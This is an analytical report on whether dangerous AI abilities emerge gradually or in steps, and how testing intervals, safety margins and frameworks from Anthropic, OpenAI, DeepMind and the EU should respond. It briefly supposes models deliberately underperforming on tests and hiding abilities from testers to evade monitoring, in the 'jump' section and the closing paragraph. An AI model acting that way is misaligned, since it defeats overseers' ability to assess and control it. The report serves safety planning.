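The best of these scores rose by about 1.7 points a month from June to October 2024 and at the same rate from October to April, with no jump in this short series. The match between the two rates is partly luck, because a test of this size has a margin of error of about five points either way, and two models released within weeks of each other differed by six.

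AISI's trends report also describes rapid improvement in every domain tested, with models quickly overtaking expert baselines. Overtaking experts isn't evidence of a jump, because a steadily rising score would also pass the expert baseline at some point.

It is also hard to say when models' biological knowledge became hazardous. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. These developers had lost confidence that the dangerous ability was absent, without having seen it appear. Such a loss of confidence can happen even when scores rise gradually.

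### What makes a release look like a jump?

Long gaps between measurements are one reason progress can look like a jump. According to AISI, no model could complete an expert-level cyber task before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them. Several models came out in between, so the increase may have been more gradual than those two results alone suggest. METR also warns that its list of models is incomplete. In May 2026, it had no time horizon estimate for GPT-5.5, one of the two models that broke AISI's trend.

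The record also depends on which models one follows. Open-weight models are those whose parameters anyone can download. AISI found that GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model it had tested, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months. Someone who followed only open-weight models would have dated the same level of skill to June 2026 instead of February.

Tests can also run out of difficult questions. METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable on the 228-task set, and the longest task in AISI's cyber suite takes an expert 12 hours. Once a model solves nearly every task, testers can't tell how far its ability exceeds the test. They then write a harder one, on which scores start again from zero and may jump as soon as a model is good enough. This happened with Zero Energy within a year.

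Finer scoring can show progress while pass/fail scores are still zero. METR asked models to design AI evaluations that it could use in its own research. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR found none of them good enough to use, so a pass/fail score would still be zero. On METR's graded ratings, the best models had improved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

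Even a well-measured jump may be large because of the units it is measured in. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. He found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. A modest improvement can therefore take a model from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one, while going from 30 minutes to five hours, also a tenfold increase, takes a much larger improvement. GPT-4's horizon was near the bottom of the two-to-30-minute range and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was above it, so some of the growth between them required only a modest improvement.

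Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that calling one release a big leap and another a small step requires a scale on which each unit stands for the same amount of improvement, as a degree does for temperature. In his view, no such scale exists for AI ability. This is a good reason to distrust comparisons between the sizes of improvements on different tests. It matters less for a single concrete outcome, such as whether a model can take over a particular network.

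A model that deliberately underperformed on tests could also make its successor look like a jump.

### Better elicitation and Fischer's two levels

Testers can raise a model's score without changing the model. On The Last Ones, a larger budget raised Opus 4.6's average from 9.8 steps to 15.6. That gain is about as large as the lead Mythos Preview later had over Opus 4.6. If testers had given Opus 4.6 the smaller budget and Mythos Preview the larger one, they would have seen a jump about twice as big as the real one.

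The software that connects a model to its tools has a smaller effect. When METR changed this software and kept the tasks the same, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes and GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 to 6.0. Much of the variation in these changes is noise, but GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better with the old software. Sonnet 4.5's rise of a third is equivalent to about a month and a half of progress at the current rate.

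Further training between releases can also matter. In AISI's tests, a later version of Mythos Preview took over The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the first version. That difference alone could be chance, since two models with the same success rate of a little under half would differ by at least three successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. But the later version also solved a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before.

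Developmental psychologists have studied a similar effect in children. Kurt Fischer distinguished a child's functional level, the best the child does alone, from the optimal level, the best the child does with strong support. An experimenter gives this support by showing the child the key parts of a good answer and then asking the child to answer in their own words. The experimenter does not do any of the task for the child.

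In a 1986 study by Fischer and Kenny, students explained how pairs of arithmetic operations, such as addition and subtraction, are related. With support, the quality of their explanations rose sharply in the middle teens. Without it, the same students improved slowly and reached a lower level. Fischer argued that the upper limit on what a child can do rises in spurts, but that ordinary performance usually falls short of that limit by an amount that depends on practice, interest and familiarity, which smooths out the curve. The same child can therefore seem to develop in stages when tested with support and gradually when tested without it.

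If language models followed this pattern, strong elicitation would sharpen the differences between releases and weak elicitation would blur them. AISI's results fit the first prediction, since recent models gain disproportionately from larger token budgets and the gap between old and new models therefore grows with support. AISI limits every model to 2.5 million tokens per task in its horizon tests, but allows up to 100 million on the ranges, where performance is still rising at that limit.

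The second half of Fischer's pattern fits badly. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 broke the cyber trend under the small, fixed budget, where the pattern would predict smoother growth. A more generous budget therefore can't have produced that departure. Snell and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments also count against the pattern, because extra training made a skill appear in weaker models, which gave an earlier sign of it rather than a sharper spurt.

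A more basic weakness of the comparison is that AI elicitation methods improve from one release to the next, so a jump under the best available methods may come from the model, the methods or both. Fischer's experimenters gave the same help at every age, so the help could not have caused the spurt. To copy Fischer's design, testers would have to run old and new models under the same two conditions, including the newest methods on the oldest models. This gets harder every year because developers often withdraw old models. METR could re-estimate only 14 of its 33 models in January 2026, partly because some were no longer available.

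## How much warning does each view allow, and how should testing be arranged?

A developer needs time to put safeguards in place, so its alarm has to go off before an ability becomes dangerous. How early it has to go off depends on how the ability grows over calendar time. If the ability grows gradually, a short calculation gives the lead time needed. If it arrives in one step, an alarm based on the ability itself will always go off too late.

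### The margin for gradual growth

Suppose an ability doubles every *d* months, testers measure it every *T* months, and the developer needs *R* months to put safeguards in place. In the worst case, a model scores just under the alarm level on one test. Nobody tests again for *T* months, and the safeguards take another *R*. In that time the ability grows by a factor of

2^((*T* + *R*)/*d*),

so the alarm level must be at least that far below the dangerous level. This factor is the safety margin.

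METR's latest doubling time for time horizons is 3.6 months. If safeguards take three months, the dangerous level must be about 3.2 times the alarm level with tests every three months, and 5.7 times with tests every six. A developer that considered a 32-hour horizon dangerous would have to set the alarm at about 10 hours with quarterly tests and at under 6 hours with half-yearly ones. Even daily tests would require a factor of about 1.8, because the safeguards would still take three months.

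Not every ability grows by doubling. The best scores on the Virology Capabilities Test rose by about 1.7 points a month, so the margin for that test is about 10 points with quarterly testing and 15 with half-yearly testing. The calculation also needs a dangerous score to subtract the margin from, and nobody has established one for that test.

Measurement error can matter more than growth. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but the confidence interval went up to 66 hours, 5.5 times as high. A developer allowing for that much error would have to multiply 3.2 by 5.5, giving a margin of about 17. Adding long tasks to the test might therefore help more than running it more often.

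The doubling time can also change. If the margin for quarterly tests is based on METR's first estimate of seven months, it is only a factor of 1.8. At the current pace, an ability grows by that factor in 3.1 months, so the alarm could go off just as the ability became dangerous. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into one index of general ability, found such a change in April 2024, when growth in the best scores sped up by 90%.

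### When the ability arrives in one step

If an ability arrives all at once at a random moment between two tests *T* months apart, it goes undetected for *T*/2 months on average. Putting safeguards in place then takes another *R* months. If *R* is three, the ability is present without safeguards for an average of 4.5 months with quarterly tests and 6 months with half-yearly ones. A margin doesn't help, because the score never passes through the levels that would set off the alarm.

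Testing more often shortens this period only if the tests stay good. Suppose each test has a chance *q* of detecting the ability, independently of the others. The average time until someone sees it is then

*T*/2 + *T*(1 − *q*)/*q*.

Quarterly tests that each detect an ability 70% of the time take 2.8 months on average to find it. If testers worked twice as often but only had time for hurried tests that detect it 40% of the time, the average would be 3 months. In practice, a test that misses an ability once will probably miss it again for the same reason, so hurried testing may add more delay than these figures suggest.

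For steps that come with new models, testing each model before anyone uses it makes more sense than testing on a fixed schedule. The *R* months then delay the release instead of leaving people exposed. This works for both gradual and sudden growth, but it depends on good elicitation and on the developer's willingness to wait. The testing must also cover use inside the company, which can begin long before release.

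### Discrete skills with roughly known dates

If an ability arrives in one step on a date that researchers can partly predict, the developer needs a margin measured in months. Researchers might, for example, predict the date from the ability's component skills or, if the quantization model is right, from how often the ability helps to predict text.

Suppose the errors in such forecasts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of *σ* months, and the safeguards take *R* months to finish. To have a 95% chance of finishing them in time, the developer must start *R* + 1.64*σ* months before the forecast date. If *R* is three months and *σ* is two, that is 6.3 months ahead. If *σ* is six, the developer must start almost 13 months ahead. The safeguards will then be ready nearly 10 months early on average, so such a vague forecast leads to much the same policy as no forecast.

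Warnings during a training run are usually shorter. In the small transformers that learned to continue repeated patterns, the skill took about 1.19 times as many training steps to appear as its precursor did. If the same ratio held in a large run and the precursor appeared after two months, the skill would appear 11 or 12 days later. The developer could pause the run in that time but could not build safeguards that take three months.

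### Four ways to respond

A leading indicator is a quantity that changes before the ability does. The table compares it with the three other responses, assuming that safeguards take three months.

| Response | Gradual growth | One step, date unknown | One step, date roughly known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test every three months instead of six | Cuts the margin from 5.7 to 3.2 | Cuts the average unprotected period from 6 months to 4.5 | Helps most around the forecast date |
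| Set a safety margin | Works while the doubling time holds | No effect | Works if the margin is in months |
| Track leading indicators | Can reveal a change in the doubling time | Helps only if something measurable changes first | Supplies the date |
| Adopt safeguards before seeing the ability | Protects, but may be months or years early | The only full protection for a model already in use | Protects if the work starts early enough |

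Cutting *R* helps in every column, and a developer can do this by building and testing safeguards in advance but leaving them switched off. If it could then activate them within a week, quarterly tests would need a margin of about 1.9 instead of 3.2, and an ability that appeared suddenly would go without safeguards for an average of 1.7 months instead of 4.5. The developer would pay for engineering work it might not need for some time, but users would not face refusals and delays in the meantime. Of the measures considered here, this seems the best value for someone who doesn't know which view is right.

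### The cost of acting on the wrong view

The UK AI Security Institute's cyber results show how a developer that expects gradual growth can be caught unprepared. Suppose the developer had considered an eight-hour cyber horizon dangerous. With the institute's doubling time of 4.7 months, quarterly tests and three months to prepare safeguards, its margin would have been a factor of 2.4, which puts the alarm level at 3.3 hours. The trend estimate for the best models in April 2026 was about 40 minutes, so the developer would have expected the alarm in early 2027. But in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the institute's tasks of eight hours or more. A developer that tested before release could still have held such a model back, but its safeguards would have been far from ready.

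The opposite mistake is to prepare for a step when growth is gradual. An ability now at 1/64 of the dangerous level, doubling every 3.6 months, will reach that level in 21.6 months. A developer that starts building safeguards today and turns them on once they are ready will have them running more than 18 months before they are necessary. A developer that relied on a margin and quarterly tests would have them ready at most three months early. The first developer would therefore spend well over a year longer refusing legitimate requests from biologists or security researchers, and funding safeguards with money that could have gone to a nearer danger.

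Whether that price is worth paying depends on how bad the hazard is. Suppose the ability has a chance *p* of arriving each month, safeguards cost *c* a month, and an unprotected hazardous ability does *h* of harm a month. Safeguards adopted now will run for an average of 1/*p* months before the ability arrives. Ignoring the chance that it arrives while the developer is still building them, early adoption is cheaper if

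*c*/*p* < *h*(*T*/2 + *R*).

With *p* at 5%, quarterly tests and three months to put safeguards in place, adopting them early is worthwhile if a month of unprotected hazard does more than 4.4 times as much harm as a month of safeguards. With *p* at 0.5%, the hazard has to do more than 44 times as much harm. The ratio would plausibly be much higher than either figure for a hazard that could kill many people, but it might not be for petty fraud.

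Relying on forecasts also risks false alarms. A leading indicator can signal an ability that never develops, as the precursor did in all ten blocked runs of one experiment. People who have sat through several false alarms may ignore a true one.

### What safety frameworks require

The first safety frameworks measured the interval between tests mainly in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Effective compute is closer to model scale than to calendar time.

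Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. It also set a sixfold buffer between the alarm and the dangerous level. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests at every doubling of effective compute. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. All three companies have since revised these documents, and the numbers here come from the original versions.

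Anthropic's buffer follows the same logic as the margin calculated above. Effective compute can grow by up to a factor of four between tests, which leaves a factor of 1.5 for running the tests and responding. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, it would take about two months to grow by a factor of 1.5.

Such a scheme works only if no hazardous ability goes from undetectable to dangerous within a sixfold increase. Scores on three-digit addition rose from 8% to 80% between two GPT-3 models, the larger of which used about 13 times as much computing power. Testing at every fourfold increase would have added only one measurement between them, and we don't know what the score would have been.

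In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed elicitation. The detection formula shows why this can be reasonable under the sudden view. Under the gradual view, the longer interval raises the necessary margin from 3.2 to 5.7 at the current pace.

Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, developers should choose their own trigger points for lighter tests, which can be based on time, computing power or stage of development. They should also build in a safety margin, whose size the Code does not fix, to allow for weak elicitation and later improvements, and estimate when they will have a model that crosses the next level of risk. Developers can do all this under either view, but a forecast of the crossing date is useful only if something about the ability is predictable.

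Rules based on training scale have another weakness. Caputo (2025) points out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments' efforts to regulate advanced AI largely assume that models become more capable through larger-scale pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers have since made large gains with reasoning models, and a testing schedule based only on pretraining scale could miss those gains.

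### Anthropic's threshold declaration

The latest version of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, includes a threshold for the speed of AI progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if the acceleration plausibly comes from AI automating that research.

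The words "or expect" matter because a change in speed takes time to detect. Epoch's best scores have risen by about 16.6 points a year, or 1.4 a month. If that rate doubled today, the best model three months from now would be about four points above the old trend. Epoch's confidence interval for Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025, runs from 2.5 points below the estimate to 4.4 above it. A single release after three months would therefore be hard to distinguish from the old trend, and anyone who waited to observe the change would learn of it late.

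In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it fully, and recommended more leading indicators.

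Anthropic published three such measurements in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*: the share of AI research that AI does, how well people oversee its actions, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

The public version of the next risk report, in August, was less precise than the private one. Brinsa (2026) compares the two in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers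 more than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold.

METR published that review on 5 November with its own assessment of the company's pace. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. The main estimate is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

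Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. METR also guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

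Five days later, in an amendment to its S-1 (the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public), Anthropic declared the threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing this decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The day before, Anthropic had written in the documentation for its new Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

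The underlying estimate barely moved, from just below 2 in August to 1.9 in November. But the public statements changed from "not yet" to "met", and anyone who read only those might have inferred a jump. The yes-or-no threshold made a small change look abrupt, as pass/fail scoring does on a benchmark.

A safety margin would have triggered the alarm earlier. The upper end of METR's confidence interval is about 1.5 times its central estimate. With errors that large, a company's estimate must be below about 1.4 for it to be confident that its true rate is below 2. Anthropic's estimate was well above 1.4 in August, so declaring the threshold met on the basis of expected progress was sensible, though arguably late.

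Outsiders, however, can check expectations less easily than observations, and even the observations look different to them. Mowshowitz points out that the released models alone could fit a single step at Mythos with no lasting change of pace, but the unreleased ones rule that out. He says the estimate rises from about 1.7 to 1.9 when recent internal models are added. More frequent measurements distinguished a step from an acceleration, but only people inside the company had them in time.

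### Can a limit on perplexity contain a hazard?

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wants developers to pace themselves by perplexity, which falls smoothly. *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes using it to compare models. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss. A model that always gave the right next token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2.

Developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, took up the idea of agreed limits a week later. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want safeguards in place before each step up.

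overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the figures that OpenAI released:

| Model or event | Loss on OpenAI's main evaluation text |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 |
| Level at which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 |

Loss has advantages as a measure. Unlike benchmarks, it doesn't run out of difficult questions. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, accepts in a reply titled *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The loss thresholds that Du and colleagues found also support using loss as a measure.

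But a limit on loss can contain a particular hazard only if someone knows the loss at which the hazard appears, and nobody knows this for a hazard that no model has yet shown. The average loss also changes far too little to reveal the hazard. Suppose a hazardous skill matters for one token in 100,000 and lowers the loss on those tokens by 2, which makes the right token about seven times as probable. Acquiring the skill lowers the average loss by only 0.00002. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 equals the combined effect of 3,000 skills of that size, and the average doesn't show which skills the model has learned.

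Kaplan's main objection is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good answers. In his figures, reported by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 137 on Anthropic's index of general ability and o3 scored 149, although GPT-4.5 had the lower loss. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first and allowed the more capable o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal losses but scored 127 and 149. If Anthropic's scale matches Epoch's, those 22 points equal about 16 months of progress at the usual rate.

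Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much a limit could slow progress, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same loss, scores on Epoch's index rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models overall improved by 13.3 points a year. Gains from outside pretraining were therefore 52% as fast as overall gains, with a confidence interval of 35% to 75%.

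If this carried over to the leading closed models, a limit would at best roughly halve the speed of progress. If time horizons slowed in the same proportion, the doubling time would rise from 3.6 months to about 7, and the margin for quarterly tests would fall from 3.2 to 1.8. That would considerably help anyone preparing safeguards. But Ivanov doubts that the result transfers so directly, because developers who could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

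Kaplan expects this shift and thinks it would be dangerous, because he believes reinforcement learning carries a greater risk that models will depart from what people intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks during reinforcement learning contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan also says a developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable.

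These objections are strongest against a limit on loss alone, which Pachocki did not propose, and matter less if developers use loss to decide when to test. A developer could run its full set of hazard tests whenever loss fell by 0.01, which would mean six rounds between 0.76 and 0.70. If progress in pretraining sped up, as OpenAI reports that it did in 2026, the tests would become more frequent. A skill could still appear suddenly between two rounds, but the developer would find it at the next one, after a small and known amount of further pretraining.

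Reinforcement learning would need a separate trigger for testing, such as a fixed gain in general ability after all training is complete. Kaplan suggests tracking loss, general ability, how much AI is speeding up AI research, and how well a model can evade monitoring. Evasion affects every schedule described here, because a model that can hide an ability from its testers can make both the margin and the test dates meaningless.
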